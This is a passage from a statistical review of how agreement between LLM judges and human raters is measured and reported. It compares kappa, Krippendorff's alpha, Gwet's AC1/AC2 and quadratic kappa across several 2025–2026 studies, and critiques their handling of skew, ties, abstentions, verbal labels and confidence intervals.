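GPT-4o ranks first on every statistic, but on Landis and Koch's scale its agreement could be called "fair" based on kappa (0.35) or "substantial" based on quadratic AC2 (0.78). The order of the other judges depends on the statistic. For example, LLaMA 2 70B ranks last on exact agreement and kappa, fifth on alpha and linear AC2, fourth on quadratic AC2, and second on both rank correlations.

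The likely reason is that LLaMA 2 70B puts passages in nearly the right order but generally scores them too high or too low. Its agreement of 0.26 and kappa of 0.07 imply a chance agreement of about 0.20. Two raters who use four scores in the same proportions always have a chance agreement of at least 0.25, so the model and the people must have used the scores in different proportions. LLaMA 2 70B is a reasonable runner-up for sorting search results, but Mistral is the better choice for runner-up when the scores themselves matter. Pradhan and colleagues do not report each rater's average score, which would show whether a simple adjustment could repair LLaMA 2 70B's scores.

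They also give no confidence intervals. If each judge scored 117 passages, a rho of about 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the data could not distinguish LLaMA 2 70B from GPT-4o on that statistic.

All six judges are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaMA 2 from 2023, and much stronger models have replaced both. The table therefore provides useful evidence about the coefficients but little about how well current models judge legal relevance.

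### Whether skew made alpha misleading

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed, and they recommend reporting AC2 together with rank correlations. Their relevance ratings are a poor test of this because they were not very skewed. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement, p_e, gives 0.32 for GPT-4o and between 0.20 and 0.28 for the other five judges, compared with 0.25 if four scores were equally common.

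The paper's appendix illustrates skew with an example in which 90% of responses fall in one category, but the human ratings here cannot be that skewed. If people had given 90% of the passages the same score, GPT-4o would have had to give that score to at least 46% of passages to match the human ratings on 56%. p_e would then have been at least 0.90 × 0.46, or 0.41.

Some of the study's other ratings were very lopsided, with a skewness of 3.71 for one kind of hallucination and 5.13 for another, compared with -0.49 for relevance. Pradhan and colleagues report agreement between GPT-4o and people only for search relevance, but they then used GPT-4o to compare two answering systems on hallucinations, readability and several other qualities. Its agreement with people on relevance is weak evidence that it can judge those qualities.

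In the table, alpha is higher than linear AC2 for five of the six judges and lower than quadratic AC2 for all six. Whether alpha seems to understate agreement therefore depends on which weights the analyst gives AC2.

The largest increase for GPT-4o, from a kappa of 0.35 to an alpha of 0.70, comes from alpha's credit for near misses. Pradhan and colleagues do not say which distance they used for alpha, but it can't have been nominal, because without credit for near misses alpha can exceed kappa only by the small-sample correction, which is at most 0.003 for 117 or more passages. The distance was probably ordinal or interval, but the published values aren't enough to tell which.

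If alpha was computed with the interval distance, it penalizes misses in the same way as quadratic AC2, and the two differ only in their chance models. The weights would then account for 0.35 of the 0.43 gap between kappa and quadratic AC2, and Gwet's chance model for the other 0.08. In the earlier skewed table of 1 to 5 scores, the chance model accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

The two AC2 values also suggest that GPT-4o, which matched the human score on 56% of passages, missed by one point on about 36% and by two points on about 8%. These percentages describe the judge more clearly than any of the coefficients.

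Pradhan and colleagues list Cohen's kappa as unsuitable for ordered scales, but that is true only of unweighted kappa. Including weighted kappa would have made the comparison fairer. *PrivDev* (2026), a study that maps types of data in software to a privacy vocabulary, gives AC2 and alpha the same quadratic weights to isolate the effect of their different chance models.

### An error in the appendix

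The appendix to the Bloomberg study explains AC2's stability by what it divides by. According to the appendix, AC2 normalizes by a quantity proportional to

1 - (sum over all categories k of p_k²)

where p_k is the share of ratings in category k. This is wrong. The quantity is proportional to AC2's chance agreement, and AC2 divides by one *minus* its chance agreement. The quantity in the appendix is the expected disagreement in unweighted alpha, apart from the small-sample correction.

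Alpha and unweighted AC1 differ widely in the appendix's own example. If 90% of ratings fall in one category and the rest split evenly among three others, alpha's expected disagreement is 0.187. If the raters disagree on 10% of items, alpha is then about 1 - 0.10 / 0.187, or 0.47. Unweighted AC1 has a chance agreement of 0.187 / 3, or 0.062, so it is 1 - 0.10 / 0.938, or 0.89. A coefficient that worked as the appendix describes would shrink under skew as alpha does.

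The AC2 values in the table fit a plausible pattern of misses, so they seem to come from the correct formula. The mistake is probably only in the appendix's explanation.

### Scores close to the top of the scale

Later work, including *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), has cited the Bloomberg study as support for AC2. *ChemExplain* presents a benchmark of multiple-choice chemistry questions, each with a picture of a molecule or reaction. GPT-5.2 rated 1,264 candidate questions from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the 1,180 that averaged at least 4.0 entered the benchmark. Eight chemists then rated 600 of the accepted questions on the same qualities.

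Chen and colleagues chose quadratic AC2 because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale. The last column below is the mean error of a hypothetical judge that gives every question a 5, calculated from the chemists' averages.

| | Chemists' average | AC2 with GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's mean error | Mean error of always giving 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options are plausible | 4.50 | 0.948 | 0.497 | 0.50 |
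| Question is meaningful | 4.42 | 0.936 | 0.505 | 0.58 |
| Only one answer is right | 4.43 | 0.929 | 0.407 | 0.57 |
| Question needs the picture | 4.75 | 0.861 | 0.785 | 0.25 |

On whether a question needs the picture, the imaginary judge's error is less than a third of GPT-5.2's. Its AC2 would be between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on how far below 5 the chemists' lower scores were, compared with 0.861 for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose AC2 values on this quality were 0.952 and 0.973. Both values are within the range that the imaginary judge could reach without reading the questions.

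The published error of 0.785 is also inconsistent with the published averages, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.63 on this quality for the 600 questions and the chemists averaged 4.75, so their scores fell short of 5 by an average of 0.37 and 0.25. Two sets of scores with those averages can differ by an average of at most 0.62 per question.

The questions the judge rejected are better evidence for it, because a judge that always gave a 5 would have rejected none. The chemists rated 60 of the 84 rejected questions without knowing the judge's decision. On whether the question needs the picture, they gave these an average of 2.70 and GPT-5.2 gave them 2.69, far below the averages of 4.75 and 4.63 for accepted questions. All 600 accepted questions also met the 4.0 threshold on the chemists' scores.

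The main sample was skewed partly because Chen and colleagues drew all 600 questions from those the judge had already rated highly. A sample that mixed accepted and rejected questions would have had more varied scores, and a weighted kappa or alpha for it would have shown whether the judge could tell good questions from bad ones.

### Two doctors and three judges

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) studied short fictional descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder that eleven LLMs wrote from three kinds of prompt. The most detailed prompt specified how the patient's symptoms cause one another, and the least detailed gave only demographics and the type of trauma.

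Two doctors and three LLM judges each rated 330 of the vignettes on 18 items. Oren and colleagues used AC1 for the 11 yes/no items and quadratic AC2 for the seven items scored from 1 to 3, mainly because some answers were very common. These are three of the seven graded items:

| | Clarity | Clinical importance | Explicit diagnostic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average, full prompt | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
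| Doctors' average, bare prompt | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.33 |
| AC2 between the doctors | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AC2 between a doctor and a judge | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| AC2 between two judges | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.999 |

Across all seven graded items, AC2 between a doctor and a judge ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. Most of these values would count as "substantial" agreement, but they don't show that the judges' scores reflected the differences the doctors saw. The doctors rated vignettes from the full prompt as clearly better on explicit diagnostic signs. The judges agreed with one another almost perfectly on this item, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge that Oren and colleagues also ran on the complete set of vignettes, gave scores near the maximum whatever the prompt. A judge that gave every vignette a 3 on this item would have an AC2 of about 0.76 to 0.86 with the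 doctors, and the real judges' values lie inside that range.

On clarity, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated vignettes from the bare prompt very slightly higher, while the doctors rated them more than half a point lower. Its AC2 on this item was still 0.79 with one doctor and 0.72 with the other. A researcher who relied on those values and used the judge to compare prompts would have got the comparison wrong. Oren and colleagues warn that agreement between raters is not by itself evidence that a text is faithful to its specification.

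AC1 was more informative on yes/no items whose answers varied. The doctors found a sense of current threat in 86% of vignettes from the full prompt but only 19% of those from the bare prompt, and AC1 between a doctor and a judge was between 0.14 and 0.41. The doctors said the patient's life was impaired in essentially every vignette, so the AC1 of about 0.99 on that item shows only that the judges also nearly always said yes.

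### A student chatbot scored from 0 to 2

Alpha can also be high on short scales, as it was in *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about deferring exams. Three people and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored the chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the university's documents supported the answer) and correctness (whether the answer was accurate). The groundedness figures leave out four questions that a security filter had blocked.

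| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal alpha among the three people | 0.894 | 0.687 |
| Fleiss' kappa among the three people | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Average linear kappa between two people | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Linear kappa between GPT-5.4 and the people's median | 0.400 | 0.144 |
| Exact matches between GPT-5.4 and the median | 28 of 39 | 18 of 43 |

Farinas and colleagues explain that Fleiss' kappa is lower than alpha because it gives no credit for adjacent scores, which were common for correctness. Giving that credit reduces the shortfall from perfect agreement by about a third for both criteria, from 0.152 to 0.106 for groundedness and from 0.481 to 0.313 for correctness. The coefficient rises more for correctness because its shortfall was larger.

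The two alphas are based only on people's ratings, so they don't measure the judge's agreement with people. The judge's kappas are much lower and comparable only with the people's linear kappas. Comparing 0.894 with 0.400 would mix a difference between raters with a difference between coefficients.

GPT-5.4 also scored correctness higher than the human raters did, with an average of 1.44 against their 1.24. These scores were for the university's chatbot, which ran on a compressed version of a small open model. When Farinas and colleagues repeated the test with the uncompressed version, hosted elsewhere, the human average rose to 1.43, but GPT-5.4's rose much less. A university relying on GPT-5.4's scores would have underestimated how much accuracy the compressed model had lost.

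Agreement on correctness was much better for the uncompressed version, with 30 exact matches out of 43 and a linear kappa of 0.463. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees better with people when the answers are better, though they note that several things changed between the two versions. With so few answers, kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The change still shows that a judge's agreement with people on one system's answers may not hold for another's, even with the same rubric and questions.

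### The length of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of scale affects agreement between human and LLM scores. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. Li and colleagues compared the average human score with the average LLM score using an intraclass correlation, which, like quadratic kappa, penalizes both scatter and a constant offset. The error column gives the average gap between the two scores on the 0 to 5 scale, as a share of the scale's length.

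| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | Error, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.102 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.095 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.130 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.100 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.157 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.085 |
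| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.111 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs match people most closely on a 0 to 5 scale and least closely on a 0 to 10 scale. The evidence against 0 to 10 is stronger, because that scale has the lowest correlation on five of the six benchmarks. The overall correlations for 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 differ by only 0.013, which is too small to mean much with 150 items. Within one benchmark, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the three MT-Bench results are indistinguishable.

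An intraclass correlation does not change if every score is multiplied by the same number, so the differences between the scales reflect how people and models used them, or sampling error. AC2 would have been a poor choice for this comparison because it depends on the declared length of the scale.

The choice of scale changed some judges' scoring a lot. For each model, Li and colleagues converted the scores from the three scales to a common range and measured how well they agreed. Average agreement across models was 0.95 for ToxiGen but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, had an agreement of only 0.48. If a judge rates an open-ended answer differently depending on the scale in the prompt, validating it on one scale does not validate it on another.

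On the 0 to 5 scale, MT-Bench has the lowest correlation, 0.517, but also the smallest error, 0.085, which is less than half a point. The average scores probably varied little between answers, so even small errors were large compared with the real differences. On ToxiGen, the error is about 50% larger, but the correlation is 0.862. The correlation is more useful to a developer who needs to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

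The overall correlation of 0.853 is also higher than the benchmarks' average of 0.72, because pooling the benchmarks adds the differences between them to the variation in scores. That figure is for a panel of six LLMs. Individual models ranged from 0.60 for Mistral 7B to 0.82 for GPT-4o on the 0 to 5 scale.

### Quadratic kappa in essay scoring

Quadratic kappa is the usual measure of agreement in automated essay scoring, and studies of LLM graders use it too. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found it was the most common measure of agreement, followed by Pearson's r. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 890 quadratic kappas from studies in which LLMs scored children's short answers to the same ten questions. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still cites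 the usual minimum of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.80 for strong agreement.

A fixed threshold is risky because quadratic kappa depends on which scores the essays receive. Doewes and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that marked essays from 0 to 3, matched the human score on 66% of them and had a quadratic kappa of 0.765. When they altered its table of results so that more of the matches fell on a score of 1, but kept exact matches at 66%, quadratic kappa dropped to 0.599, below the threshold.

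Then they swapped the 1,000 matches in that cell with the five matches in a cell at the end of the scale, and quadratic kappa rose to 0.855. The weighted observed agreement was 0.958 both times, but chance agreement fell from 0.895 to 0.710 because having more essays at the end of the scale increased the variation in scores. An LLM grader with the same errors could therefore meet a kappa threshold in a class with many top marks and miss it in a class where most essays are middling.

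*Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) claims that quadratic kappa is less sensitive to skewed scores than simpler measures and suits data in which middle scores are common. It does have one advantage on such data, because a grader that gives every essay a 3 gets a quadratic kappa of 0, while its exact agreement can be high. But a concentration of matches on a middle score lowered quadratic kappa in the experiment by Doewes and colleagues. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) acknowledges that quadratic kappa is sensitive to score distributions and adds that a fixed quadratic penalty may not reflect what the levels of a rubric mean to teachers.

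Some LLM graders agree so poorly with humans that a different coefficient would not help. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared five LLMs with human graders of university essays and found quadratic kappas from -0.04 to 0.02, none significantly different from zero. An offset alone is unlikely to explain this, because the judge in the earlier example that always scored one point too high still had a quadratic kappa of 0.71. The models' scores probably had almost no relation to the human ones.

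Some studies respond to skew by dropping the chance correction. *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on students' research proposals, emphasizes raw agreement with quadratic weights for its most skewed criteria, such as whether the student had used the template. This avoids disputes about how to estimate chance agreement, but the values are high almost regardless of the raters' skill. In the earlier table of skewed 1 to 5 scores, the raw weighted agreement was 0.989, and raters scoring independently with the same mix of scores would have reached 0.969.

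Human scores contain errors, which limits the quadratic kappa that any grader can reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives this limit from classical test theory, in which each score is a true score plus random error. Uto distinguishes the quadratic kappa of a perfect grader, which always gives the true score, from that of a grader whose errors are as large as a human rater's.

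The correlation formula for quadratic kappa shows how far apart these two can be. Suppose two people mark the same essays with equal averages and independent errors of the same size, and let r be the quadratic kappa between them. A grader with human-sized errors would also get r against one of those people, but a perfect grader would get

2r / (1 + r)

because its own scores contain no error. If r is 0.70, the perfect grader gets 0.82. This is why, as Uto notes, the agreement between two people can understate the true ceiling.

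By the same formula, the usual 0.70 threshold can be impossible to meet. If two people agree on a question with a quadratic kappa of only 0.50, even a perfect grader gets 0.67 against either of them. An LLM that scored 0.65 would be close to that maximum and would still fail. If people agree at 0.90, a perfect grader would get 0.95, and an LLM could pass at 0.70 while making far larger errors than a person.

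## A comparison of 21 judges and surveys of how agreement is reported

Researchers who build benchmarks for LLM judges usually report exact match, the share of verdicts that equal the human label, with no correction for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how different the results look with Cohen's kappa. They ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. In all three of their benchmarks, the judge compares two answers:

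- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The human label records which answer a person preferred, or a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The label records which answer is correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

Exact match was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The gap averaged 0.39 on MT-Bench (range 0.34 to 0.41), 0.24 on JudgeBench and 0.10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.511, with an exact match of 0.849.

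### Ties and the gap on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues attribute these differences to the mix of labels, but they reverse the effect of balance. They say that MT-Bench's three equally common labels raise chance agreement, while RewardBench has two imbalanced labels. If both raters use the labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are equally common, and for three labels it is then one third. With that chance agreement, an observed agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 - 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, not 0.511.

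Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the size of the gap:

p_a - kappa = (1 - p_a) × p_e / (1 - p_e)

When labels are equally common, exact match exceeds Cohen's kappa by the rate of disagreement if there are two labels, and by half that rate if there are three. The table shows this gap for each benchmark, calculated from its average exact match.

| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
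| Average exact match | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Number of labels | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap expected if labels are equally common | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Published gap | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Chance correction accounts for nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench. The gap is small on RewardBench because the judges made few mistakes there. Its labels are also balanced, because the researchers randomized whether the chosen answer came first or second. RewardBench's usual software always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label would never vary and kappa would be 0 for every judge, however many pairs it got right.

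On MT-Bench, the published gap is more than four times the expected one, probably because of ties in the human labels. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only on items where the human rater preferred one answer. For kappa, they give the standard formula and compare each judge with the full set of human labels, without mentioning any exclusions. They also describe MT-Bench as having three labels, which is true only if ties are included.

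Their alpha values support this reading. On MT-Bench, alpha is 0.005 to 0.020 lower than kappa for every judge, while on RewardBench the two are equal to three decimal places. Alpha falls below kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates, as they would if people declared ties more often than the judges did.

If the kappa includes ties and chance agreement (p_e) is one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 implies that it agreed with people on about 67% of all items. Including the ties then accounts for about 18 points of the 34-point gap between its 85% agreement without ties and its kappa, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 16. Reporting kappa next to exact match is still good advice, but both should cover the same items.

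The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench but only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided the order on MT-Bench. Part of the reason may be that people's preferences between two acceptable answers are harder to predict than which answer is correct. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the rankings may not hold for judges that reason before they answer.

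### A judge that repeats its own bias

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on the same pairs and calculated alpha across the runs. They also showed every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of times the judge picked the first answer. A judge that never declares a tie and ignores position picks the first answer exactly half the time, because each answer comes first once.

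Qwen3-8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992) but also the largest position bias of all 21 judges (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge can be both reliable and biased because one that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts in every run. Repeated runs measure only random variation, so the answers must be swapped to detect position bias.

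The figure of 0.192 seems too high for the stated measure. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win about 59% of the time, a bias of about 0.09. The published value is close to the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which would be twice that bias, or about 0.19.

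The evidence of bias is clearer on JudgeBench, where the model reversed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. Its kappa there was 0.289 and its alpha was 0.257. This gap implies that the model chose one position about 20 percentage points more often than that position appeared in the labels. For most of the other judges, the two coefficients were within 0.002 of each other on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol based on these results. Researchers should report a chance-corrected coefficient, swap the order of the answers, repeat the runs at least three times and use at least two kinds of benchmark. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

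### What 24 papers reported

Rao and Callison-Burch audited how 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators reported agreement. Eleven of the papers mainly concern graded scores, seven concern pairwise preferences, three concern yes/no answers and two concern panels of judges. The remaining paper, JUDGE-BENCH, covers datasets of several types. Papers with graded scores tend to report several correlations, and those with pairwise preferences report agreement, accuracy or win rates. The audit lists Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha only for JUDGE-BENCH, and AC1 or AC2 for none of the papers.

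Few of the papers present their treatment of ties, refusals and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice. This is the audit's most useful finding, because the MT-Bench example shows how much that treatment can change a result.

The audit also warns against reporting several equivalent statistics. The usual correlations are all equal on yes/no data. Spearman's rho, for example, is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. With only two possible answers, all the yeses share one average rank and all the noes share another, so ranking just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which doesn't affect the correlation.

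Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. In the first cross-table, with cells of 40, 10, 20 and 30, the person and the judge order 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs the same way and 10 × 20 = 200 pairs the opposite way. The difference, 1,000, is the numerator of both tau-b and phi. Their denominators are also the same, so the two statistics are equal.

The warning is correct, but the audit contains no clear case of a paper that reports one statistic under several names. The papers that report several correlations calculate them on graded scores, where the statistics differ. CheckEval comes closest because its judge answers yes/no questions, but its correlations are for ratings that combine the answers.

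### Three ways to treat an abstention

In the earlier example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a person and a judge could each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" for 100 items. Each rater abstained on 20 items, and both abstained on ten of the same ones. These are the results for three treatments, with AC1 added:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
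|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Dropping items on which either rater abstains measures how well the raters agree when both commit to an answer. Counting abstentions as "unmet" suits a system that treats every unconfirmed criterion as a failure, but it hides the difference between a judge that is unsure and one that is confident the criterion is unmet. Making "cannot assess" a third label also measures agreement on when to abstain, but unless the analyst supplies weights, a disagreement between "met" and "cannot assess" counts as much as one between "met" and "unmet".

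Dropping items also favors judges that abstain on hard ones. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains on 40% of items isn't comparable with the same kappa from one that abstains on 5%. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of items left after the exclusions, next to the coefficient. They calculate coverage by multiplying the shares of items each rater answered, which would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% here. The true figure is 70% because the raters tended to abstain on the same items, so it is more accurate to count the remaining items directly.

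Ties need the same care as abstentions but differ from them, because a person who calls a tie has assessed both answers and found them about equally good. Dropping the human ties therefore removes the closest pairs from the test, and a judge that never declares a tie isn't penalized for it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the original MT-Bench study, noted that its agreement figures could be calculated with or without tie votes, so readers need to know which method a reported figure uses.

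### Decisions, criteria and whole responses

A judge that applies a rubric makes several decisions about each response. A single kappa calculated over all the decisions can differ greatly from the average of the kappas for each criterion, as an earlier example showed. A third option is to combine the decisions about each response into one verdict, such as a pass if the response meets every criterion, and calculate kappa for the verdicts.

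High agreement on decisions does not guarantee high agreement on whole responses. If a judge agrees with a person on 95% of decisions, and its disagreements fall at random across ten criteria, it would match the person on all ten for only about 60% of responses (0.95^10). If a developer blocks any response that fails a criterion, the relevant figure is agreement on the final verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting agreement at all three levels for rubrics with more than a handful of criteria, and naming the level whenever a paper gives only one number.

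Their paper ends with a checklist of eleven reporting practices. Besides the advice already described here, it asks researchers to:

- name the type of scale before choosing a coefficient;
- report the rates of ties, abstentions and invalid outputs as results in their own right;
- publish any weights used for three or more labels;
- mark a correlation or kappa as not applicable, and give the counts, when the person or the judge gives the same answer to every item.

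*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* shows why the last point matters. Two evaluators rated 120 chatbot responses about complications after wisdom-tooth surgery. For diagnosis, they both put every response in the same category, so kappa could not be calculated. For harmful recommendations, both flagged the same single response, so kappa is 1. If one of them had missed it, kappa would have been 0, although they would still have agreed on 119 of the 120 responses.

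The checklist has no separate item for confidence intervals, although the paper discusses them. The checklist also leaves out the number of labels on the scale, which a reader needs to interpret AC1 or AC2.

### Reviews of judges in healthcare

Reporting is also patchy in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts in validation, and the other 36 used a median of three. Of all 49 studies, 36 reported no test for bias, three tested for position bias, and none tested whether a judge's ratings stay stable over time.

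Li and colleagues also found that 36 of the 49 studies used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of those used no other family. A GPT judge that grades text from a GPT model may share that model's gaps in knowledge and approve its mistakes. Agreement between several such judges would not reveal this, and three clinicians checking a small sample could easily miss a rare error.

The larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.78 in the ten it compares, close to the median raw agreement of 0.83 mentioned earlier. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of chance correction. For yes/no ratings with balanced labels, a kappa of 0.78 requires 89% agreement, and skewed labels would require more. The studies that reported kappa therefore probably had easier tasks or better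 judges.

One judge in the same review, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on a task that involved checking medical concepts, but 0.24 on altered versions of the concepts. Validating the judge only on unaltered examples would not have revealed this drop.

When a study reports both raw agreement and kappa, readers can calculate the agreement expected by chance. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge that sorts answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. The judge matched physicians on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.53, compared with 0.25 for four equally common categories. The judge and the physicians must therefore each have put more than half of the answers in one category, so the study provides less evidence of how well they agree on the other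 three.

Similar gaps exist in language research more widely. James cites Klie and colleagues, who surveyed 591 text datasets and found that many papers reported kappa-type coefficients without accounting for class imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise.

### Verbal labels for coefficients

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word, usually from the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary.

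Vach and Gerke object to using this scale for AC1, as mentioned earlier. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also call it inappropriate. For yes/no ratings, the formula that links AC1 to Fleiss' kappa shows how badly the scale fits. The next table gives the AC1 that corresponds to the bottom of each band when two raters say yes equally often:

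| Band | Kappa starts at | AC1, 50% yes | AC1, 20% yes | AC1, 5% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Moderate | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Substantial | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Almost perfect | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

When 5% of the answers are yes, two raters whose answers are unrelated have "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. No single set of cutoffs can fix this, because the right cutoffs depend on the prevalence and, for AC2, also on the weights and the length of the scale.

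Labels such as "substantial" are unreliable even for kappa. Geijer and colleagues warn that kappa depends so much on the data that researchers can compare values from different studies only in broad terms. With quadratic weights, a judge that always scores one point too high can still reach the "substantial" band.

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three risk classes. The study uses "moderate" for both their agreement with the reference answers (quadratic kappa of 0.52) and their agreement with one another (AC2 of 0.44). The shared word makes the two results look equivalent, but they come from different comparisons, and the two coefficients correct for chance differently.

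The confidence intervals are another reason to avoid the word. The kappa's interval, 0.28 to 0.67, covers "fair", "moderate" and "substantial", and 30 patients are too few to determine which applies.

### Confidence intervals from whole items

James considers confidence intervals essential for agreement coefficients. Analysts often calculate them with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the rated items, with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat this several thousand times, calculate the coefficient for each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval. The method works for any coefficient, and Geijer and colleagues recommend it for Fleiss' kappa.

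The analyst must resample whole items, because resampling single decisions makes the confidence interval too narrow, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. A judge that misunderstands a response may get several criteria wrong at once, so seven decisions about one response contain less information than seven decisions about seven different responses.

Reese and colleagues' study of chatbot responses to psychosis had 448 decisions, one for each of seven criteria on 64 responses. If errors on the same response have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the disagreement rate is 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 times what it would be for independent decisions. The 448 decisions then give as much information as about 204 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 1.5 times as wide. The 64 responses also came from only 16 user messages, so resampling messages would be safer than resampling responses.

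MT-Bench has the same structure on a larger scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on six models' answers to only 80 questions. The votes on one question are not independent, so the analyst should resample questions.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest resampling the criteria to estimate the uncertainty in an average of per-criterion kappas. That makes sense only if the criteria are a sample from a larger set. When the rubric is fixed, the uncertainty comes from the responses, so the analyst should resample those and recalculate the average each time.

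Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their 21 judges, reasoning that each value covers a whole benchmark and so is not an estimate from a sample. This is correct for readers who only want to know how the judges did on those items, but most want to know how a judge will do on new ones. With 350 items, a kappa near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. Four judges on JudgeBench have kappas between 0.578 and 0.606, so their order there is weak evidence of which would do better on new items.

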